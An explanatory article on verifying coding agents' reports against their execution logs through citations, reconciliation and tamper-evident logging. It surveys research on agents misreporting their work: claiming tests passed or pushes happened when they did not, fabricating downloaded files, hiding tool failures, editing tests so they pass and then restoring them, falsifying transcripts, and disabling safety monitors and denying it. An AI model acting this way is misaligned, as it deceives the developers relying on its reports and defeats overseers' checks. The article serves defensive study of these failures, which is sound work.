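# Checking AI Agents' Reports Against Their Execution Logs by Citation and Reconciliation

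## An agent's report and the log behind it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web browser. When it finishes, it usually writes a prose report of what it did and what resulted. The software around the model keeps an execution log, which is an ordered record of the tool calls and their results. Because the report can disagree with the log, one design has a language model write the report but requires it to cite the log entries that support each claim, while automated checks flag claims that the log does not support. Most of the research behind this design concerns coding agents, which read, edit and run software.

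### How the log comes about

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the layer around the model that provides tools and manages the model's input. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, defines the term this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. For example, it might call the shell with a command that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which can then use the file's contents to request the next step. This repeats,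 sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model responds with a message instead.

Every pass through the loop leaves a record. In Codex, a tool call and its output carry the same identifier, so a reader can match each output to its call. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of 5,851 real coding sessions, notes that the harness records the calls as they happen and the agent does not compose the record, which makes the record useful for checking. If a test run ends in three failures, the log shows three failures whatever the model later reports, provided the agent cannot write to the log.

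### How the report comes about

The report is the message that ends the agent's loop, and the model generates it the same way it generates its other output. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop he describes does not compare this message with the tool results before the message returns control to the user.

Developers often explicitly ask for a summary. Sample instructions in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* tell the model to narrate its edits as it goes and to finish by summarizing the completed work, which presupposes that the work was completed. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot command-line agent distinguishes a signal that the loop has stopped from a signal, labeled "best-effort", that the model considers the task done.

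The model may also write its report without the full record in view. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long sessions overflow it. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own context window. The main agent sees only the subagent's summary, not its tool calls. If the main agent's conversation is later summarized too, parts of the final report may be based on a summary of that summary.

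The accuracy of an agent's report matters mainly because most people don't read the log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe that developers rarely follow each action, and that an agent resuming the work in a later session depends on records of what came before, so the report often becomes the main account of what has changed and what has been established. They found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled.

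### Claims, overclaims and omissions

In one case, an agent wrongly reported a fix without making anything up. A user had said that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit, but the routine discarded every database command it received because each chunk of commands began with a comment, so it never created the tables.

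A *claim* is one statement in a report that someone can check on its own. An *action claim* is a claim that something was done, such as "I added the initialization calls." An *outcome claim* is a claim that a result or state was reached, such as "The tables now exist." The log records actions directly, but it records an outcome only if a tool call's output showed it.

An *overclaim* is a claim of work or success that the log contradicts or does not support. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, counts a builder's report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Yang and colleagues also count claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish, though they note that such a claim is not necessarily false and that a missing test alone is not enough to fault it. The wider definition suits a reviewer better. An agent that reports passing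 tests without having run them has overclaimed even if the tests would have passed, because the recipient is relying on a check that never took place. But a count of overclaims under this definition may include true claims, and studies that use different definitions can report very different rates for the same behavior.

Log entries *support* a claim when someone reading them would accept the claim because of what they contain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes support from what happened during the run and from what influenced the outcome. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The fact that an agent read a file shortly before writing a sentence about it is therefore not enough to show that the file supports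 the sentence.

An *omission* is something in the log that the report leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turn this into a number:

omission = 1 − (log entries that at least one claim refers to ÷ all log entries)

If an agent made 50 tool calls and its report refers to 5 of them, omission is 0.9. A high value is not a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every file the agent opened would be unreadable. It matters which entries are missing. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a session in which an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that, for certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from another device could crash the page instead of logging the user out. The agent's progress reports did not convey this condition, and a supervisor who had only the reports would have had no reason to ask about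 it.

A *log citation* is a pointer from a claim to one or more log entries, or to a passage within an entry. *Reconciliation* means comparing the whole report with the whole log to find claims that lack evidence and events that the report doesn't mention. A system needs both, because following citations from the claims misses any event that no claim refers to.

### Three ways to tell a reviewer what happened

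Most agents today report in **free prose**. It is short and can state what the work amounts to, but it loses information. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 37 coding tasks. The accumulated reports averaged 6,564 characters, compared with 25,477 for everything shown in the terminal. A language model correctly answered 52.0% of questions about the state of the work when it had only the reports, 73.6% when it had the whole terminal display, and 92.7% when it had the full execution record. Free prose also gives the reader no way to tell whether a sentence is based on a test run or on nothing.

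**A mechanical list of events** shows the files read, commands run and results returned, as the harness recorded them. No model composes the list, so it cannot contain an invented test run. But it is close to useless for answering a reviewer's question. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) write in *LEDGER*, "Visibility, however, is not the same as auditability". A reviewer usually starts from a conclusion and works backward, asking what supports it, which action produced the file in question, and whether anything checked that file afterwards. With a flat list, the reviewer has to reconstruct those connections by hand, which takes more work as the session gets longer.

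**Prose whose claims cite the log** is meant to stay readable while tying each claim to a record that is independent of the agent's account. OpenAI used this approach in Codex, which it launched in May 2025. The system message published in *Introducing Codex* (2025) instructs the model to cite lines of a file or numbered lines within an identified chunk of terminal output in its final response. The cited material must be directly relevant to the words just before the citation. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) makes the motive clear. In early testing, Codex often falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. OpenAI's measures against this included citations, further training, and a complete log of actions for the user to inspect.

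*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) carries the idea further for agents that answer questions about images. These agents typically show a list of tool calls and a final answer, but don't link each sentence of the answer to the observation behind it. Yu and colleagues call this the provenance gap. To close it, their model generates a record with each sentence that identifies the tool call behind it, the passage or detail that supports it, and whether the support is quotation, condensation or inference.

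Cited prose is useful because it lets a reader, or a program, go straight from a claim to its evidence. In a session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors and poor style, and filtered its output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues argue that printing the linter's line beside the claim would have exposed the problem, since the line shows only that the run finished, not that the code had no errors.

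The weakness is that the model that writes the claim may also choose the citation, and citing a real entry can make a claim look supported when it isn't. An agent in the same study pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The record did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older version of the code, so a citation to it would have looked valid without supporting the claim.

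Cited prose is still worth trying because it replaces the vague question of whether a report is honest with narrower questions about each sentence, namely whether the cited entry exists and whether it supports the sentence. A simple program can answer some of these. It is less clear whether reviewers make better decisions as a result. Yang and colleagues recommend that claims name their supporting records, but they describe the effect on recipients' decisions as untested.

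### An invented example

The following session is invented. A coding agent has worked on the login code of a program. Its harness recorded ten entries:

| Entry | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| E1 | Read `auth/session.py` |
| E2 | Run the authentication tests: 3 failed, 41 passed |
| E3 | Edit `auth/session.py` |
| E4 | Run the same tests: 44 passed |
| E5 | Edit `auth/token.py` |
| E6 | Search for `legacy_login`: found in `api.py`, `cli.py`, `admin.py` and `jobs.py` |
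| E7 | Edit `api.py` |
| E8 | Edit `cli.py` |
| E9 | Commit |
| E10 | `git status`: "ahead of remote by 1 commit" |

Here `legacy_login` is an old function that other files call. A commit saves a set of changes in the local copy of the project; a push sends saved commits to the remote, the shared copy on a server; and `git status` prints the state of the local copy. The agent's report contains five claims:

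| Claim | Wording in the report |
|---|---|
| C1 | "fixed the session bug in `auth/session.py`" |
| C2 | "all 44 authentication tests pass" |
| C3 | "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" |
| C4 | "pushed to the remote" |
| C5 | "did not touch the database configuration" |

The report does not mention the edit to `auth/token.py`. All five claims have the same confident tone, and none carries a citation yet.

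### The steps of the design

1. The harness records the log and gives every entry an identifier that a claim can point to.
2. The model writes the report, and the system splits it into claims and sets the evidence that each one needs.
3. The model, or a separate program, attaches log citations to the claims.
4. A check decides whether the cited entries support each claim. Fixed rules can settle some cases; others go to a judge, a language model whose task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim.
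5. Reconciliation compares the whole report with the whole log, for claims without evidence and for events without mention.
6. The results go back to the agent for correction, into the training of later agents, or to the reviewer along with the report.

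## What agent reports get wrong and what they leave out

In the real sessions that researchers have examined most closely, agents usually misreport what their work achieved, and the edits, tests and pushes behind such a claim are often real. Agents also sometimes report actions they never took. A program can easily flag those by looking for each claimed tool call in the log, but this check can miss a false claim about results when the actions behind it are real.

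### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues drew their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. To be sure that each claim really was a problem, they kept only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. They found 395 such claims and compared each one with the session's records. For 56 claims the records could not settle what had happened. They sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes:

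| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success: 235 (69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing, or part of the problem remains |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The code fails under a condition that the claim covers |
| | Intermediate result as proof | 56 | A real edit or a limited check stands in for a result that the agent did not establish |
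| Misreported observations: 45 (13.3%) | Check outcomes | 21 | The check had a different result, or does not justify the stated verdict |
| | Action history | 13 | The claim misstates whether or when an action happened, or what it changed |
| | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
| Faulty technical explanations: 42 (12.4%) | Causes | 25 | The agent presents a guess about a cause as established |
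| | Rules | 17 | The agent states a wrong rule about how a tool or program works |
| Misattributed evidence: 28 (8.3%) | Object | 13 | The agent credits work on one feature or service to another |
| | Version | 12 | The agent credits work or a result from one version to another |
| | Source | 3 | The agent names the wrong origin for a piece of information |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one subtype. Two authors coded the claims independently. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

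Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether an action happened, when it happened or what it changed. A program that only matched claimed actions to tool calls would therefore have missed most of the other 326.

The way Yang and colleagues collected the claims probably affects these proportions, because a user is more likely to notice a program that still crashes than a test run that never took place. Invented actions may therefore be more common than the table suggests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who also used SWE-chat, found clear examples of invented actions when they checked a sample of claims by hand. One agent reported "All tests pass" after running only text searches over the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push. A third said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) when it had only inspected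 the results of an automated run. Matching the claims to tool calls would catch all three errors.

### Real work behind false claims

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the necessary changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch (a separate line of changes within a project) and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (the contributor's own copy of the project), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent then tried pushing to a different branch name, which changed nothing, before discovering that it was using the wrong repository.

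Every action in this case took place, and a log citation for "Done" could have pointed to the merge, the tests and the push. To find the error, a checker needed to compare the push's destination with the branch that the pull request tracked, which takes more than the word "push" in a log entry.

The agent that reported a live service "deployed and healthy" made a different mistake, because its healthy result came from an older version of the code. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. The log entry for the healthy result named the older commit, so comparing that commit with the new build's would have exposed the error, but looking only for the word "healthy" would not.

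Sometimes a claim is false but nothing in the log contradicts it. An agent working on a plugin (an add-on for a larger program) tested whether the plugin could start by itself. The test used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally" and assured the user that it would not hang. The user tried it at once, and it hung. The test result was genuine, but the test did not involve the services the plugin would use in practice. A checker would have to notice that the claim covered more than the test did.

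Other errors can be caught with simple arithmetic. One agent created 4 files describing pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed 10 files, the original 6 and the 4 new ones.

### How often reports contain false claims

Yang and colleagues selected the admitted cases for being wrong, so those cases show what kinds of claims go wrong but not how often. To estimate how often, they drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports outside the study's scope, 435 remained. One author compared each report's claims with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels.

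Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A reviewer who finds one such claim therefore has good reason to look for others.

The 37.24% figure describes the sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Only one report was taken per session, so reports from sessions with many reports were less likely to be selected. The true share in the sample could also be higher, because incomplete records left some claims unresolved, and the 162 reports exclude those whose only doubtful claims were unresolved.

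Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search a larger collection of 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as a claim that an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. Only violations of a developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common.

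This is a share of complaints, not of reports. It leaves out every false claim that the developer missed or fixed without commenting, so it cannot be used to confirm or contradict the 37.24% figure.

Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. They suggest that training may reward working code more reliably than honest reporting because tests can measure working code much more easily. However, the increase was not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions when they analyzed the two separately. Command-line sessions had a larger share of reporting problems (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors) and became more common during the period, which may explain part of the rise. Because the overall rate of episodes fell, the larger share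 also does not show that false reports became more frequent.

These three studies also share data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed, and Yang and colleagues took their admitted cases from Tang and colleagues' annotations. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used SWE-chat, in a version where Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of sessions. The developers in these studies all chose to make their logs public, so agents in private company projects may produce different errors.

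### How much of the log a report covers

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated omission, the share of log entries that no claim refers to, for the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report. The mean was 90.6% and the median 94.9%.

Most of this is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one log entry, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can cover four entries at best:

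lowest possible omission = 1 − 4 ÷ 59 ≈ 0.93

Even a perfectly chosen set of four claims would score 0.93. The matching rule also undercounts the actions covered by claims that summarize several of them. In the invented login example, the claim "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" covers the edits to both `api.py` and `cli.py`, but the formula would count only one. On the other hand, the language model that matched some of the claims was too lenient toward the agents, so it may have counted some entries as covered when they were not.

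The score is also a poor warning sign that a developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened, after adjusting for session length and the number of actions and claims.

Their second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They told it not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the log and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of inferred actions that were correct with the share of actual actions that the model inferred:

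F1 = 2 × correctly inferred actions ÷ (inferred actions + actual actions)

The mean F1 was 0.202, described in the paper as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score. If the model correctly infers four actions from the report and no others, but the log has 59, then F1 is 8 ÷ 63, or about 0.13. A report with a low score can therefore still be true, but a reader who has only the report cannot tell how the agent got its result, and so cannot judge whether to trust it.

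### Drift toward the plan

Agents often announce a plan and then do something else. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan and compare it with a log, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The researchers wanted to know whether the final report in such cases describes what the agent did or what it had planned.

They turned the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of the same six action types. To compare two sequences, they found the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with or without other items in between. They then calculated two scores:

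divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ length of P

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ length of R − LCS(R, L) ÷ length of R

Divergence is 0 when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited and tested the code. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

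Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the repair score rose as the agent diverged further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.548. Reports tended to be closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when divergence was highest.

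Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. The maximum repair score rises with divergence, but high divergence does not guarantee a positive score, so the positive scores are still evidence of drift. This evidence is coarse because most reports contain only a few claims and the six action types do not distinguish an edit to the planned file from an edit to another file.

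Given this finding, a checker should not accept an agent's announcement of an action as evidence that the agent took it. A session transcript contains the agent's messages as well as its tool calls, and the message "Next I'll run the tests" shows only that the agent announced a test run. If a checker accepted that message as support for "I ran the tests", it would approve the kind of claim that drift produces.

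### Reports on tasks that agents cannot complete

An agent that cannot complete its task still has to write a final message. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something necessary was broken or missing. The instructions did not ask the agents to lie or explicitly pressure them to succeed. GPT-5 judged whether each final response disclosed the problem.

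| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool failed | No report of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | No report of the gap | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The requested file was unreadable, but a similarly named file was readable | An answer from the other file, with no mention of the switch | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
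| The agent had no download tool | No report of the failed download | 72.1% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | No report of the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22.3% of tasks where the agent had no download tool and 45.0% of tasks where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues did not count a case as fabrication if the agent gave any hint that the file was synthetic.

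An invented file is especially hard to catch through citations, because the log would contain a successful write and then a successful read of the same file, and an agent could cite both. A checker would have to trace the file back to its origin to see that the agent had written the contents itself.

Telling three of the models not to guess and to report problems lowered the rate of undisclosed failures from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. Removing answer-format requirements, such as having to choose one of several options, also lowered the rate for all three. A report template with a space for the result but none for "could not complete" may therefore encourage false claims.

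These percentages come from 2025 models in deliberately broken environments, so they do not measure how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the most common failures as simple forms of deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. To reduce such deception, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits and cope better with broken tools, but noted that these measures were imperfect. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed that a nonexistent file was missing, but it failed to report 72.5% of failed downloads when it had no download tool.

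OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. That figure covers misaligned behavior in general, so it does not show how often the model falsely claims to have completed a task, or how much this has improved.

### False claims and intent to deceive

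Researchers often call this behavior deception, but their definitions differ in whether they require intent. Guo and colleagues use a function Φ that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. They apply it once to the final report R and once to the actual course of the work τ, both judged against the user's goal g. An agent engages in "upward deception" when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

In other words, the report indicates success but the work failed. The formula does not include the agent's intent, so it would cover the agent that wrongly announced that its database tables would exist, even though that agent had apparently misunderstood its own code. OpenAI, by contrast, defines a "covert action" as the deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, so a mismatch between a report and a log is not enough by itself to meet OpenAI's definition, though it can meet Guo and colleagues'.

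Some logs make an innocent mistake less plausible. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, an agent searched a document for the dose of a drug, and its own code printed "Dose found: None". The agent then answered with a specific dose. Unlike the agent with the database tables, it had evidence that it had failed.

Even so, Guo and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume the model intends to deceive. Training teaches models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, and a tool error often appears as a short line of text with no instruction about how to respond. The model may continue as though the step had worked and make up a plausible result. Pressure can add to this tendency. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, found higher rates of deception on all three of its task types when the instructions gave the agent an incentive to misreport. In its case studies,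 agents could mislead by presenting partial progress as full completion, without fabricating any facts.

Developers can also struggle to explain a false statement by their own model, even with access to its reasoning. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why agents weakened safety monitoring. One agent in the report removed a monitor and then denied doing so.

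A checker can flag a false claim without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive, because the comparison with the log is the same either way. Intent matters more for deciding how far to trust the agent's citations. An agent that misread a test result may cite the log entry that shows the mistake, but an agent concealing a failure has a reason to cite something else.

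## What a log must record before a claim can cite it

Each of the ten entries in the invented login example includes the details needed to check a claim, such as which file the agent edited or how many tests passed. A real log has those details only if the harness stores them. If it doesn't, a claim can cite a genuine entry and still be impossible to check.

### What each entry needs

Every entry needs an identifier that stays the same for the life of the log. Entries E2 and E4 record two runs of the same test command, with three failures in the first and none in the second. If the claim "all 44 authentication tests pass" cited only "the test run", a checker would not know which result to read. Line numbers are a poor substitute because they can change when a harness rewrites its file. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders can check the records kept by five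 coding harnesses, and found that two of them rewrote the whole file at every step.

An entry also needs the call's arguments, its full output and its exit status, which is the number a program returns when it stops (zero normally means success). Without the arguments, E7 and E8 would both read "Edit", and nobody could tell which calls to `legacy_login` the agent had replaced. Without the output, E10 would show that the agent ran `git status` but not that the local copy was still one commit ahead, so the log would lose its best evidence against the claim "pushed to the remote".

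A command's output and its exit status can each reveal errors in the other. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) wrote a program that compared agents' claims with logged test runs, but it treated the exit status of a whole command as the test result. If an agent ran the tests and then successfully printed a file in the same command, the program counted a pass even when the tests had failed. The program flagged only one of five reports in which an agent had claimed passing tests before running any. After Ghosh fixed this fault and another in how the program read claims, it flagged all five. Dai and colleagues tested the opposite case by changing a failing test's output so that both the model and the log received a pass. A separate record of exit statuses exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

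A log must record the order of events, because a test result applies only to the code as it was when the test ran. The 44 passes in E4 came before the edit to `auth/token.py` in E5, so they don't cover the code the agent handed over. Without the order, "all 44 authentication tests pass" would look fully supported. When several agents work at the same time, their logs also need clock times, because separately numbered logs don't show whether one agent's edit came before or after another agent's test run.

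The log should also identify the version of each file that an entry used or changed. A harness can do this with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes whenever they do. The claim "fixed the session bug in `auth/session.py`" depends on E4 having tested the version that E3 produced. Without versions, a checker has to assume that nothing else altered the file between those two entries.

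A log's record of edit-tool calls may miss some file changes, because an agent can also change files through the shell. Ghosh studied 55 solutions in which agents had passed an incorrect test by writing special code for it. A program searched the log for the edits responsible by looking for the test's full input values, and found none. Only nine of the solutions contained those values, and agents had written all nine to the file through shell commands, in sessions where the harness kept no file versions. LEDGER, the review system built by Kim and colleagues, reads file paths from the text of commands and their output, so it could miss a file that a script changes without naming it.

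The log also needs a hash of the files after every call, because hashes taken only at the start and end miss temporary changes. In three of Ghosh's sessions, an agent edited a test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next call. Comparing the files after every call would have shown that the claim "I did not modify the tests" was false, even though the first and last versions were identical.

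The claim "did not touch the database configuration" needs the same protection, but no single entry can prove it, so a checker has to look through everything the agent did, including the work of any subagents. Suppose the agent in the example had given `admin.py` and `jobs.py` to a subagent, which replied "done". The claim "Replaced every call to `legacy_login`" might then be true, but nobody could check it if the log held only the reply. The log must record the subagent's tool calls and link them to the call that started the subagent.

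### Where capture leaks

LEDGER collects events partly through hooks, which are points where the harness runs an outside program, such as before and after a tool call. Kim and colleagues caution that hooks may not catch every route to a tool or every event outside the shell, so they treat a copy of the session transcript as the authoritative source. They also add "coverage records" that mark missing or unfamiliar rows, so that a checker can tell whether the log shows no push because none occurred or because it may have failed to record one.

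Transcripts can also have gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, either for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument. Since SWE-agent rejected the missing calls, they probably made no edits, but a reader could not check a claim about what the agent had attempted. Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an independent account and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not have identified those 33 from the records alone.

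Truncated output can make a false claim look true. If the search result in E6 stopped after two matches, the log would list only `api.py` and `cli.py`. The agent edited both, so "replaced every call" would appear true. A harness can avoid this by logging the full output even when it gives the model a shortened version. It cannot recover text that the agent's own command discarded, as when one agent filtered linter output down to a single line.

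Compressing the conversation causes a similar loss if the summary replaces the original entries in the log as well as in the model's context. Even if the log keeps the entries, an agent working from the summary may no longer have the identifiers it needs to cite them, so the summary should include those identifiers.

A crash can also leave an action without a recorded result. If a harness writes an entry only after a call returns, and the connection drops during a push, the log will contain no trace of a push that may have succeeded. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that records an intended action before sending it and marks the outcome "unknown" if no result arrives. A checker should likewise not treat a missing result as evidence that the action never happened.

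Some events never pass through the harness. In one of Ghosh's sessions, two network packets appeared only in the operating system's counter, and they most likely came from a package manager checking for updates. A harness log alone could not confirm a claim such as "made no network requests".

### Observations and testimony

A message from an agent is testimony, whereas a test result is an observation that a tool returned. A subagent's "done", like an announced plan, shows only that the subagent said it. To support the claim "replaced every call to `legacy_login`", the main agent would have to cite the edits and a later search that found no remaining calls.

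The position of text in a log doesn't always reveal who wrote it. An agent can run a command that prints "44 passed", and the harness will store those words as tool output. Only the command's arguments show that the agent supplied them.

Language models are poor at distinguishing an agent's own words from other text in its log. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of agent runs and asked them to quote their evidence and label where it came from, then used a fixed rule to identify the author of each quotation. For the three models, 69%, 41% and 48% of quotations came from something other than the agent's own words. The models' labels overstated these shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the records. It is safer for the harness to label the author of each piece of text as it writes the log than to leave this to a judge.

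Testimony can also change as agents pass it along. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, sent claims through a chain of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info" because the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent was a fresh call to a small open model with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next agent but received no new evidence to use for verification.

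Cao and Dou ran chains that used one model throughout and a chain of five different models in a fixed order. In the text-only condition, each agent received only the previous agent's summary. In the other condition it also received the claim's provenance, meaning its support status, source, evidence and history. A separate language model then compared each output with the original claim. After five stages, the results were:

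| Result | One model, text only | One model, with provenance | Five models, text only | Five models, with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Added information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Kept only part of the claim | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost the original claim | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

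In the text-only chain of five models, an average of 59% of the factual statements in the final output had no support in the original claim or the available evidence. With provenance, the figure was 2.9%.

The size of this improvement is hard to interpret. Agents in the provenance condition received the claim in a labeled field, which may simply be easier to copy than running text, and Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record separately. They also do not state how many claims they used. Their framework doesn't verify anything, so an intact claim is no better supported than before. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, the Mistral model returned the full provenance correctly in only 64.60% of outputs, and this failure may be more useful for log design than the improvement. If the harness itself attaches entry identifiers to a subagent's claims, the identifiers don't depend on each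 model copying them.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to alter the log, and developers cannot assume this is the case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

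The basic protection is to store the log outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's commands run. Append-only storage accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A hash chain makes changes detectable by computing each hash h from the current entry e and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes "3 failed" to "0 failed" in E2, the stored hashes stop matching from that entry onward. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't change it, or sign the entries with a secret key the agent can't access. Ghosh's harness signs every tool call on the host machine, outside the sandbox. Others can then check that the record is unchanged, although they have to trust Ghosh that the key never left the host.

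The choice of protected fields also matters. *TrajMark* (2026) describes a check on coding agents' logs that covers the recorded actions, the links between them and their execution status, but not the rest of the tools' output. The check could miss a changed test count if the status stayed the same.

Even a signature over every field shows only that the log has not changed since signing. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and then made aider write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

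To catch errors of this kind, Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared it with the harness's log in both directions. In runs with GPT-5.5, for which they had fixed the comparison rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it did find SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of them. Reading the log carefully was much less effective. On a different set of altered logs, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the alterations and a human panel 37%.

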